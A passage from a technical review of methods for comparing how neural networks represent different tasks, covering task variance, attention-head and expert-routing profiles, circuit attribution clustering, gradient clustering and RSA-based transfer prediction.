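where $\hat\alpha$ is the regression coefficient that makes the entries of $K'$ as small as possible overall. They tested it on the first layer of several image classifiers, using 20 images. Before the correction, two networks with randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the related pair.

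The correction helped mainly in early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether CKA could distinguish pairs of trained networks from random pairs. At the fourth of eight layer blocks, the corrected version identified every trained pair, while the original identified none or 28%, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. These experiments compared whole networks, but one could apply the same subtraction to a single network's similarity matrix before clustering, with $K^0$ measuring shared words or matching formats. The result would then depend on how completely $K^0$ captures the inputs' wording and format.

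Subtracting the effect of the surface can also remove differences between tasks when task and surface vary together. If the entries of the task matrix and the surface matrix have a correlation of $r$, regressing out the surface matrix removes $r^2$ of the variance in the task matrix, or 64% at $r=0.8$. If every sum is multiple-choice and every translation is a direct question, subtracting the average activation for each format removes the entire average difference between the tasks. If both tasks appear equally often in both formats, the same subtraction leaves that difference intact.

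## Comparing which units, heads and experts each task uses

Another way to compare tasks is by which parts of the network they engage. For each task, the researcher records how strongly it engages every component, such as a unit, an attention head or an expert, and collects the numbers in a vector called a usage profile. Two tasks count as similar if their profiles point in similar directions:

$$s(A,B)=\cos(u_A,u_B)$$

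where $u_A$ has one entry per component. Direct sums and multiple-choice sums could lie far apart in activation space because of their format and still have similar profiles, if the same components handle both.

A profile averages over all the inputs of a task, so the researcher has to define the tasks beforehand. Profiles therefore can't show whether the inputs of one task group together, or whether the network uses two procedures for one task, although clustering attributions for individual examples can. Profiles are more useful for judging how related tasks are and, when combined with interventions, whether the tasks share a computation.

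### Task variance in networks with 20 tasks

Average activity is the simplest thing to record, but a unit can be active throughout a task without affecting the answer. In 2019, a group of neuroscientists studying recurrent networks proposed a measure called task variance. They ran a network on task $A$ with many different stimuli and measured how much the activity of each unit $i$ varied between them:

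$$\mathrm{TV}_i(A)=\Bigl\langle\bigl(r_i(j,t)-\langle r_i(j',t)\rangle_{j'}\bigr)^2\Bigr\rangle_{j,t}$$

Here $r_i(j,t)$ is the unit's activity at time $t$ in trial $j$, and the angle brackets are averages. A unit with activity 0.9 in every trial has a task variance of 0. A unit with activity 0.2 for half the stimuli and 0.8 for the other half has a task variance of 0.09. A unit that only signals which task is under way has a task variance of 0 on every task. Task variance therefore detects the algorithms described in the first section, but not the classifier that selects them.

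Neuroscientists trained networks of 256 units on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. In the Go task, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus, and in the Anti task it responds in the opposite direction. The delayed versions remove the stimulus before the response, so the network has to remember it. Other tasks require comparing the strength of two stimuli or deciding whether they match. A separate input specifies the task.

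They then clustered the units, using each unit's 20 task variances as its coordinates. They chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which needs no labels and compares each unit's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. One network had about 15 clusters. One was specialised for the Anti tasks, and another took part in comparing two stimuli, both when they appeared together and when a delay separated them. The clusters seemed to correspond more to processes that several tasks share than to single tasks.

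The neuroscientists tested this by cutting the outgoing connections of selected units. The clearest results came from two tasks in which every stimulus has two properties and the network must judge by one and ignore the other. One group of units took part almost only in the first task, another almost only in the second, and a third equally in both. Silencing the first group destroyed performance on the first task but left the other decision tasks intact, whereas silencing the shared group impaired all five decision tasks. This is good evidence of shared computation because it includes the control that comparing positions lacks.

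For a closer comparison of two tasks, they computed the fractional task variance of every unit:

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{TV}_i(A)-\mathrm{TV}_i(B)}{\mathrm{TV}_i(A)+\mathrm{TV}_i(B)}$$

A value near +1 means that the unit takes part only in $A$, and a value near −1 means that it takes part only in $B$. The distribution of these values can reveal relations that a single similarity score hides. For example, every unit that served the simpler task of comparing two simultaneous stimuli also served the harder, delayed version. A distance can't show that one task's units are a subset of the other's, because a distance is the same in both directions.

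### Clustered and compositional representations

The neuroscientists distinguish two properties, and a network can have either or both. Its representation is clustered if different groups of units serve different tasks, and compositional if the network represents a task as a combination of parts that other tasks also use.

To look for composition, they averaged the activity at the end of the stimulus over all stimuli, which gave one vector $v$ for each task. In many independently trained networks,

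$$v_{\text{delayed Go}}-v_{\text{Go}}\approx v_{\text{delayed Anti}}-v_{\text{Anti}}$$

The difference presumably represents remembering the stimulus. The four vectors lay close to the corners of a square, as the four kinds of prompt did in the first section, so a tree would misrepresent these tasks too.

The relation also held for the network's behaviour. The neuroscientists replaced the input for delayed Anti with the combination Anti + (delayed Go − Go), with the Go input set to −1. The network performed delayed Anti well, but it failed with several other combinations. The same arithmetic did not work for the matching tasks. The networks had therefore learned only some of the relations implied by the task definitions.

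Rotating the activations preserves these differences and every distance, but it spreads each cluster's role over all the units. A network can therefore be compositional without being clustered. Usage profiles depend on which axes the individual units occupy, so they contain information that distances don't. When the neuroscientists applied random rotations as a baseline, the distributions of fractional task variance changed clearly, which showed that the specialisation belonged to the individual units.

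Whether clusters formed depended heavily on the activation function. The neuroscientists trained 256 networks, varying this function, the architecture, the initial weights and two penalties. Among those that learned all 20 tasks, more than 80% of networks with ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or a rectified tanh had two, the fewest the procedure allowed. In the tanh networks, most units were about equally involved in both tasks of a pair, even for pairs that used almost separate units in the softplus networks. The neuroscientists did not explain why. The learning rule described by Alleman and colleagues may explain part of the difference, since a ReLU unit that happens to respond more strongly to one group of inputs tends to specialise in it further.

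The separate groups for the two property-judging tasks also mostly disappeared when the network learned the tasks one after another, with a penalty that protected weights important for earlier tasks. Most units took part in both tasks. A researcher comparing usage profiles would therefore call the same two tasks partly separate in one network and closely related in the other.

Yang, Ganichev and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory*, applied task variance to a larger network that follows written instructions about sequences of images. The network's 44 tasks are built from eight operators, such as selecting an object or comparing two attributes. The units of its controller, a recurrent part that coordinates the rest, again formed clusters. One direction in the controller's average activity also separated several tasks about shape from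 the corresponding tasks about colour. Yang and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Because the operators in every task are known, one could also test whether tasks that share more operators have more similar profiles.

### Shared dynamics

Knowing that two tasks use the same units doesn't tell us whether the units do the same thing in both. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, address this by comparing how the network's state changes over time. While the input $u$ stays constant, the network's update rule $F$ leaves some states $h^*$ unchanged:

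$$h^*=F(h^*,u)$$

A network's fixed points are states where its activity does not change. Their positions, and how nearby states move towards or away from them, describe what the network does during a phase of a task. A dynamical motif is a structure of this kind that the network reuses. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* summarises the finding that motifs are shared between tasks and between periods of a task.

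Suppose two tasks require the network to remember an angle, then reproduce it in one task and give its opposite in the other. A ring of fixed points, one for each angle, could hold the memory in both tasks, and only the response would differ. Finding the same ring in both tasks would be more specific evidence of a shared computation than finding the same units active.

The method suits these networks because their inputs stay constant within each phase. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which includes 15 such tasks, gives this as the reason fixed points make the computation interpretable. A language model receives a new token at every step, so this analysis doesn't carry over directly.

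### Attention heads in nine language models

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, profiled 22 tasks in nine openly available language models from four families, with up to 8 billion weights. They were studying how storing weights with fewer bits damages accuracy, and they wanted to know whether the damage followed the circuits for particular tasks. For each attention head $i$, they recorded the activation $a_{A,i}$ on task $A$ and subtracted the average over all tasks:

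$$c_{A,i}=a_{A,i}-\frac{1}{22}\sum_B a_{B,i}$$

They compared these profiles by cosine similarity and clustered the tasks with Ward linkage, trying two to eight clusters. The silhouette score had a sharp peak at two. Every model drew the same line, with formal tasks such as matching brackets on one side and the rest on the other. A lower, broad plateau appeared around five clusters:

| Group | Tasks |
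|---|---|
| Formal or structured | Bracket matching, logic puzzles, algorithms, invented operators, copying by rule |
| Short completion | COPA, OpenBookQA, LAMBADA, Winograd, WinoGrande |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, BoolQ and, in seven models, CoQA |
| Factual retrieval | Jeopardy questions, questions from Wikidata |
| Multiple-choice selection | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, PIQA |

A few tasks did not cluster consistently across the nine models. Identifying the language of a text clustered with the formal tasks in seven of them. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, clustered with seven different sets of tasks. Adding the MLP neurons to the profiles made the clusters less distinct in eight of the nine models.

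Hu and Ramachandran conclude that tasks group more by what they require than by their surface labels. The behaviour of language identification fits this, since a model can treat it as pattern matching. The separation of OpenBookQA from ARC also fits, since they separate even though both contain elementary science questions. Their other example, that ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge grouped together in all nine models, is weaker evidence because the two share a source and format, so similar wording would also group them. Prompt length could also explain the groups, because reading comprehension comes with long passages and the completion tasks are short. Scoring the groups against length and layout would help to separate these explanations.

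The groups describe relative activity within each model. A head in Llama has no counterpart in Qwen, so nobody can check whether the same head responds to bracket matching in both. The models share the pattern of similarities between tasks, but each may produce it with quite different heads.

Hu and Ramachandran chose five groups because that was the finest division that stayed stable in all nine models, so the groups' stability is partly a result of how they were selected. The two-way split doesn't have this problem, since they chose it by silhouette score, without reference to the other models.

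In the same study, storing the weights in 4 bits changed the profiles. Across 198 combinations of task and model, larger changes in a profile's direction went with larger losses of accuracy ($r=0.38$), but controlling for both the model and the category of task reduced the correlation to 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Changes in a profile's strength did predict the loss of accuracy. A profile's direction can therefore distinguish broad kinds of task, but it is a poor guide to how well the network performs any one of them.

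### Learned filter weights for 40 facial attributes

In the networks of Suteu and Serban (2025), in *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization*, the usage profile is part of the network. All the tasks share the same filters, which are units that each detect one visual pattern across an image. Each task $t$ multiplies the output of filter $i$ by its own learned weight:

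$$I_{t,i}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_{t,i}}}$$

This weight lies between 0 and 1, and the list of weights for a task serves as its profile.

Suteu and Serban trained seven networks from different initial weights on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes/no attributes. The filters of separately trained networks don't correspond to each other, so Suteu and Serban compared each network's table of similarities between attributes, as in RSA. The average Spearman correlation between the networks' tables was 0.8, over 780 pairs of attributes.

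Suteu and Serban then combined the clusterings from the seven networks into ten groups. One contained smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth, and another contained most of the hair attributes together with wearing a hat. "No beard" was in the same group as goatee and moustache, although its answer is usually the opposite of theirs, because all three depend on the same part of the face. They suggest that the groups reflect where the attributes are on the face.

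That can't explain every group, because baldness, a double chin and wearing a necktie also ended up together, and these are spread from the top of the head to the collar. They may occur together in photographs of older men. Networks trained on the same labels would all pick up such a correlation, so it could contribute to the figure of 0.8. Comparing the profiles with the correlations between the labels would show how much it contributes.

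Suteu and Serban also tried to control relatedness directly. They trained a network on photographs of indoor scenes to predict both depth and a copy of the depth values with random noise added. As the noise increased, the profiles of the two tasks became less similar. But the noise averages to zero, so the best prediction for the noisy copy is still the true depth, and in principle both tasks need the same computation at every noise level. The profiles may therefore have diverged because the noisy task's training signal got worse, in which case the experiment isn't the graded test of distances that the experiments with invented instructions lacked.

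The distances also depend on the learning rate of the profile weights. When that rate was the same as the rest of the network's, the weights stayed near their starting value of 0.5, and the tasks' profiles hardly differed. At 1,000 times the network's rate, nearly all of the weights became 0 or 1. Suteu and Serban used 100 times the network's rate, which gave the best performance in their comparison.

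An intervention partly supports the profiles. In a three-task network, removing the most important filters specialised for one task harmed that task much more than the other two. This shows that the weights identify filters a task needs, but it doesn't test the ten groups of facial attributes.

### Activity and need

Removing components one at a time can be misleading if several of them can do the same job. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, consider all combinations instead. Their small network predicts the features of 350 animals, and its 36 tasks are kinds of feature, such as an animal's category or its size. A layer of 24 units represents the task. A mask $m$ switches some of these units off, and if $p$ is the accuracy on task $t$ under that mask, the mask receives the probability

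$$P(m\mid t,\text{correct})\;\propto\;\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A mask that leaves accuracy at 95% therefore gets 19 times the weight of one that leaves it at 50%. If the probable masks include a unit as often as they omit it, the task doesn't depend on that unit. If they nearly always include it, the task needs it, and if they nearly always omit it, the unit interferes. Nam and colleagues turn this into an importance between 0 and 1:

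$$\text{importance}_i=1-H(m_i\mid t,\text{correct})$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits of whether the mask keeps unit $i$. A unit that 90% of the probability favours keeping has an importance of 0.53.

Importance and activity had a correlation of 0.66. Many units were highly active during tasks that barely depended on them, so a profile based on activity will include components that a task doesn't need.

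The difference mattered less for comparing tasks. Nam and colleagues measured the distance between two tasks as the average number of units one would have to switch to turn one task's distribution of masks into the other's. These distances had a correlation of 0.89 with the cosine similarities of the ordinary activations. However, the correlation was only 0.66 when the formula used plain accuracy instead of odds, and they had chosen odds partly because the results then agreed better with other measures. A simpler measure, based on whether the same masks harm both tasks, had a correlation of only 0.50 with cosine similarity.

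No single unit identified the task. Knowing whether a mask kept a particular unit typically reduced the uncertainty about the task by about 4%, while knowing the whole mask reduced it by 83%. Comparing whole profiles therefore makes more sense than searching for a unit dedicated to each task.

The method is hard to extend to large models. With 24 units there are about 17 million masks, but the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B would give more than $10^{308}$. Nam and colleagues suggest sampling the masks, but say this may still be difficult for models with billions of weights. Their network also has a layer that represents the task, which a language model lacks.

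### Expert routing

Some language models contain components that look designed for this kind of comparison. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many parallel MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) measures usage by the average weight that the router gives expert $i$ on the inputs of a task:

$$u_{A,i}=\mathbb E_{x\in A}\bigl[g_i(x)\bigr]$$

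Routing differs between tasks. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) compares the routing of prompts from four task categories. Similarities were 0.83 to 0.85 within a category and mostly 0.58 to 0.64 between categories. Categories usually differ in vocabulary too, so some or all of this difference may come from the wording rather than the task.

*RA-MoE* (2026) identified the experts most associated with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in English, Chinese and Spanish versions. The overlap between two sets of experts is the number in both divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.458 between languages, compared with 0.054 between GSM8K and the exam questions of MMLU, both in English. If the sets are equally large, two languages share about 63% of their experts, and the two English tasks about 10%.

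That is some of the best evidence here that a grouping can persist when the wording changes completely. But the shared mathematics experts received only about 18% of the routing weight in each language. GSM8K and MMLU also differ in format and subject matter, so the experts may be specific to word problems or numbers rather than to a kind of reasoning.

*The Illusion of Specialization* argues that many of the same experts work together whatever the domain, and calls them a "standing committee". Tasks can still differ in which other experts they use. Suppose two tasks both give a weight of 0.3 to each of the same two experts, and 0.2 to each of two others that only that task uses. The cosine similarity of their routing profiles is still 0.69. A measure based on all the routing will therefore emphasise the committee, while the differences between tasks will be clearer in a measure based on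 the experts most specific to each task.

Load balancing complicates the comparison further. Developers often add a penalty during training that pushes the router to use all the experts about equally. If task $A$ makes up a share $\pi_A$ of the tokens and there are $E$ experts, perfect balance requires

$$\sum_A\pi_A\,u_{A,i}=\frac{1}{E}\quad\text{for every expert } i$$

A load-balancing penalty constrains only the average use of experts over all tasks. Every task could spread its tokens evenly over all the experts, which would make their profiles identical, or each task could have its own experts. If the penalty applies to small batches that each contain a single task, it pushes the profiles towards being identical. Balance also makes common tasks look more widely distributed. With ten equally used experts, a task that supplies 70% of the tokens has to use at least seven, while one that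 supplies 10% could use just one.

*Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* compares its results with a baseline that represents balancing alone. Prompts in the same category were more alike than balancing alone would produce, and prompts in different categories were less alike.

When routing is unbalanced, rarely used experts can look specialised by chance. If four categories are equally common and an expert receives five random tokens, the chance that at least four come from one category is 1 in 16. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore compares every expert with a simulated random one. This accounts for both small samples and the few common words that dominate any text.

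Routing may not reveal the tasks. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports results for models trained with three objectives. Routing was diffuse and showed no clear match between tasks and experts when models were trained with the ordinary loss, with or without a balancing penalty. When the loss rewarded routing by task, most tasks went to their own expert. Accuracy was comparable in all three cases, so a network can perform the tasks about as well whether or not its experts divide them up.

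### What agreement between networks establishes

If task similarities are much the same in seven networks with different starting weights, they are unlikely to be due to chance in the initialisation. A grouping that appears in nine language models from four families can't be a quirk of one architecture or one company's training data. Not every method gives results that recur across networks, and the clusters in Nguyen and Kornblith's image classifiers mostly did not.

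Agreement between the networks doesn't show that the groups are correct, because all the networks may be responding to the same irrelevant property. The nine language models read the same 22 sets of prompts, and a program that recorded only prompt length would group those sets the same way every time without revealing anything about how the models work. Untrained versions of the models would be a useful baseline here too.

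Reproducible results can conflict, as they did in the cognitive-task networks. Softplus networks trained from different starting weights consistently used largely separate units for the Anti task and a decision task, while tanh networks consistently used the same units for both. Each result may correctly describe its own kind of network, but we can't infer from either how closely the two tasks are related in general.

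Interventions are a better check on what the groups mean. In the language models, a researcher could switch off the heads that respond most strongly to bracket matching and see whether the model stops solving the logic puzzles but can still do reading comprehension. Li and Subramani's results show why reading comprehension is needed as a control.

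## Tests by circuits, gradients and transfer between tasks

Switching off a group of heads tests a grouping that a researcher has already made. A researcher can also derive the groups from causal effects, by recording which connections inside the network affected the answer to each prompt and clustering those records. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* does this, after showing that the standard way of finding circuits can merge two separate computations into one circuit.

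### How attributions differ from activations

The method treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and each edge carries the output of one node to another. Every prompt has a corrupted partner of the same length that calls for a different answer. The partner of "10 + 50 =", for example, is "27 + 13 =". An edge's attribution estimates how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if that edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every edge, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million. The usual shortcut is

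$$s(e;x)\approx\bigl(a_e(x')-a_e(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_e}$$

where $a_e$ is the vector on edge $e$, $x'$ is the corrupted prompt, and $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and a wrong one. Most of the experiments use a refinement that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

An edge can carry a large activation and still have an attribution of zero, either because the activation is the same on both prompts or because changing it wouldn't affect the answer. A multiple-choice sum and its corrupted version are both multiple-choice, so an edge that carries only information about the format has an attribution of about zero, even if it accounts for most of the distance between activations. Format can still affect attributions if the network sends the numbers along different edges in the two formats, but that would be a real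 difference in computation.

An edge that signals only "this is a sum" also cancels out, because it is the same on both prompts. Attributions therefore tend to miss any classifier that recognises the task, as the original study of indirect objects did.

### One faithful circuit for two tasks

To find a circuit, researchers usually average the attributions over a dataset and keep the edges with the largest averages. They then replace the values on all other edges with those from the corrupted prompts and measure the circuit's faithfulness:

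$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the score gap with only circuit $C$ intact, $m(G)$ the gap for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the gap with nothing intact. A score of 1 means the circuit alone produces the same gap as the whole model. Scores can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

The experiments tested GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four tasks: indirect object identification, addition, continuing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding, where a model is given "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to output what box D contains. They tested each model only on the tasks it could do with reasonable accuracy.

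The researchers found one circuit for each task, then another for an equal mixture of two tasks. The results for addition and entity binding in Llama, with each circuit limited to 5% of the edges, were:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit could do the other task, but the circuit from the mixture could do both. A reader who saw only the last row might conclude that the two tasks share a computation.

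A circuit found on a mixture of two tasks can work for both even if the tasks share no edges. Suppose each task depends on three edges, which score 1 on its own prompts and 0 on the other task's. In an equal mixture, all six edges average 0.5. If every other edge averages 0.1, these six rank highest and the circuit keeps them all. The circuit can then perform both tasks, because it contains the three edges each one needs and the other three don't interfere. Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is sufficient and doesn't penalize edges that a particular prompt doesn't use.

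The edges of the real mixed circuit fit this explanation. Of these, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. The two tasks don't have to supply equal numbers of prompts. In GPT-2, when only 30% of the prompts were for indirect object identification, the mixed circuit's faithfulness on that task was still 88% of that of the task's own circuit. With the cruder attribution formula, however, two of nine task pairs didn't show the effect, and one mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

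Li and Subramani found that removing one task's components often harms other tasks almost as much. This is compatible with the poor faithfulness scores between tasks, because removal tests which components a task needs, while faithfulness tests which are enough to perform it. Addition and entity binding could both need the same early components, and the addition circuit would still fail at entity binding because it lacks the other components entity binding needs.

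### Circuits for variants of the same task

If one circuit can cover two tasks, a circuit found for a single task may also combine several computations. To check for this, the researchers made 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the number of people or boxes, the wording or word order, or the kind of name (for instance, from "Mary" to "Person X"). They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from each comparable variant.

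Suppose the circuit from variant $i$ is tried on variant $j$. The transfer fails if it scores lower than $j$'s own circuit by more than a noise floor, which the researchers estimated by resampling the test prompts. The 136 pairs of variants gave:

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
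| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. For addition and repeated sequences, 12 of 14 pairs transferred both ways. The evidence that the network uses several computations within one task is therefore strong for some tasks and weak for others.

According to the paper, one-way transfer may mean that one variant's computation includes the other's, or that the two are distinct but overlap. A third possibility is that one of the circuits is poor. In Qwen, the circuit for two-box lists with full stops between the items scored only 0.45 on its own prompts and 0.53 on the lists with commas. The comma circuit scored 1.10 on its own prompts and 1.07 on the full-stop lists. The rule counts this as one-way transfer, although the full-stop circuit did no worse on the comma lists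 than on its own prompts.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model can use different computations for one task. In all three models, the circuits for indirect objects failed to transfer between prompts with real names and prompts that label people with letters. Llama's circuits also failed to transfer in either direction between three-person prompts and prompts with an added filler sentence. The other three pairs differ in which box the question asks about, and each includes questions about the last of eight boxes.

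Some of these failures were narrow. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth box fell short on the fourth by 5.9 percentage points, just above the noise floor of 5.3. That floor reflects only the choice of test prompts. Finding each circuit again from new prompts would add more variation, possibly a lot, since circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an edge overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of only 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so edge overlap can't distinguish the two. For pairs that failed both ways, it was 0.45.

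### Clustering prompts by their attributions

The researchers clustered the prompts by their attributions so that averaging would not hide separate computations. For each prompt, they recorded which edges made up the smallest set holding 99% of the total attribution. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation, to reduce each list to 20 numbers, and k-means to divide the prompts into groups. They then found a separate circuit for each group. For comparison, they also split the prompts at random into the same number of groups.

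In all three datasets that mixed tasks, one per model, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, the method produced seven clusters without a preset number. Four held indirect-object prompts and three held repeated sequences, and the circuits for one task's clusters mostly failed on the other task. The circuits from random splits worked on both tasks, as expected from the mixture experiment.

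The result is clean, but the problem is easy because a sentence about two people in a shop looks nothing like a repeated list of names. Clustering the inputs by their words alone would probably separate them too. Perfect purity is also weak evidence that seven was the right number of clusters.

Separating the variants is a harder test. In the seven pairs whose circuits failed in both directions, all the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The entity-binding result is especially useful because wording alone is unlikely to explain it. Those prompts share the same vocabulary and layout and differ only in which box the question asks about.

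The circuits supported these groups less consistently. Four of the seven pairs showed a clear division, with different circuits covering different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker one. Random splits showed a division in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splits. The researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants because their automatic method produced too many. An unlabelled dataset wouldn't provide that number.

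Clustering attributions can therefore detect large differences in computation, including some that don't come from wording. On the pairs where it failed, the two variants may use the same computation, or the difference may be too subtle for the method to detect. Reducing the attributions to their strongest 20 directions could hide a small but consistent difference, just as a dominant format can hide an operation in ordinary activations.

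### Clustering tokens by their gradients

An earlier method groups predictions by how training on each one would change the weights. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn discrete skills, and that performance improves smoothly with scale because it averages over many small jumps. To look for these skills, they clustered tokens from a large collection of text. Each item is one token to be predicted and the text before it, which is close to what Kaarel and co-authors wanted from a task map.

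They chose 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million weights outside its embeddings, predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1, which means a probability above about 90%. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because such tokens are very common and early attempts failed to group them. For each remaining token $i$, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention and MLP weights:

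$$g_i=\nabla_\theta L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\bigr)$$

They converted the cosine similarity of each pair of gradients into an angular similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\hat C_{ij}=1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}\right)$$

Unrelated gradients, which are at right angles to each other, score 0.5. They then divided the tokens into 400 groups with spectral clustering. This method treats the similarities as connection strengths in a network, gives each token coordinates based on the main patterns of connection, and applies k-means to those coordinates.

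A gradient combines an activation with information about its use. Take a weight matrix $W$ that multiplies an activation $h$, and let $\delta$ be the signal that comes back from the loss and indicates how the result should change. The gradient for $W$ is $\delta h^\top$, so for two inputs

$$\bigl\langle\nabla_WL(x),\nabla_WL(x')\bigr\rangle_F=(h\cdot h')(\delta\cdot\delta')$$

Two inputs have similar gradients here only if both their activations and their backward signals are similar. In a transformer, several token positions contribute to the gradient, so the expression becomes a sum over pairs of positions. If a direct sum and a direct translation have similar activations only because of their format, their backward signals may still be unrelated, which would make their gradients dissimilar.

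The same formula suggests a weakness. Two predictions of the same token tend to have similar gradients, because the backward signal starts from the token that the model should output. Most of the clusters did contain predictions of a single token, but Michaud and colleagues read through them and judged that the predictions usually also shared a coherent reason. One more abstract cluster contained various numbers, each continuing a numerical sequence such as a numbered list. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster seemed to involve choosing a noun that had appeared earlier, while another consisted of predictions of "time" after "Once upon a".

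They also ran the method on parity puzzles with 500 subtasks. Inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average than inputs from different subtasks. This is better evidence than judging clusters by reading them, because the subtasks are known and the answers are only 0 or 1. But the cluster sizes didn't match the true frequencies of the subtasks. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the slope was about −1.1 for the clusters, but the true slope was −1.4. So the cluster sizes in Pythia are an unreliable guide to how often the model uses each skill.

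Spectral clustering assigns each token to one group, which assumes that one skill produced the prediction. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes, which they take as a sign that several skills contribute. They selected tokens with very low loss partly to avoid this problem, but doing so also limits the resulting map to easy predictions.

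The method also takes a lot of computing resources. The gradients for 10,000 tokens contain about 190 billion numbers even in this small model, and a model with 7 billion weights would need almost 400 times as many. Using gradients also doesn't remove the freedom to rescale a hidden layer. In the earlier example with a stretched format axis, the activations are larger along that axis and the backward signal is smaller. These two changes affect the gradients of different weight matrices and generally don't cancel.

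The clusters may reflect shared computation, but no intervention confirms it. Attribution clustering, a later method that also uses gradients, tests each group's circuit on other prompts and compares the result with random splits. Its results on variants of one task were mixed, which suggests that we shouldn't accept gradient clusters on appearance alone.

### Predicting transfer between vision tasks

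Another check is whether tasks that look related in activation space also help each other in training. Taskonomy, a project on 26 vision tasks with over 4 million images of building interiors, provides measurements for this comparison. It trained a network for each task, then measured how well that network's internal representation could support the other tasks.

Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, tried to predict these results without any transfer training. They passed the same 500 images through the networks for 20 of the tasks and recorded the compressed output of each network's encoder, the part that turns an image into an internal representation. They then compared the networks by RSA. Because the encoders all had the same architecture, differences between their similarity matrices should come mainly from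 what each network had learned to do.

Hierarchical clustering divided the tasks into three families: two-dimensional tasks such as finding edges, three-dimensional tasks such as estimating surface angles, and semantic tasks such as naming objects. Almost all the networks were similar in early layers and diverged with depth. The correct outputs for the same images grouped by the form of the output rather than into these three families, so the networks' representations contained information about the tasks that the labels alone did not.

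The RSA scores agreed fairly well with the measured transfer. Over 17 tasks, the average Spearman correlation between a task's RSA scores and its transfer results was 0.76. Dwivedi and Roig also used RSA to choose a starting network for each task. The chosen network transferred best for 7 of the 17 tasks, was among the best three for 14, and was among the best five for 16. Choosing at random from the 16 other networks would give about 1, 3 and 5 tasks.

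The three broad task families may explain part of this success. If most three-dimensional tasks help each other, picking any member of the right family would often give a network in the top five. Repeating the correlation within each family would show whether RSA also predicts the finer differences between tasks.

RSA takes much less computation than measuring transfer. A complete transfer table for 20 tasks has 380 entries, one for each ordered pair, and each needs some training. RSA needs one pass of 500 images through each of the 20 networks. Rankings from 400 images correlated above 0.99 with those from 2,000. A new task needs its own network, but a small one trained on images from a single building gave similar rankings to the full-sized network, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.85 across the tasks compared.

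Dwivedi and Roig then tried a task from outside the collection, which was to label every pixel in the photographs of the Pascal VOC dataset. They trained a small network on it, ranked the Taskonomy networks by their similarity to it, and used several of them as starting points for full training. The scores measure how much the predicted regions overlap with the true ones:

| Starting network, from most to least similar | Score |
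|---|---|
| Object recognition | 64.9% |
| Scene recognition | 65.3% |
| Edges where one object hides another | 65.0% |
| Semantic segmentation | 64.9% |
| Copying the image | 59.0% |
| Finding vanishing points | 58.9% |
| Random weights, for comparison | 60.8% |

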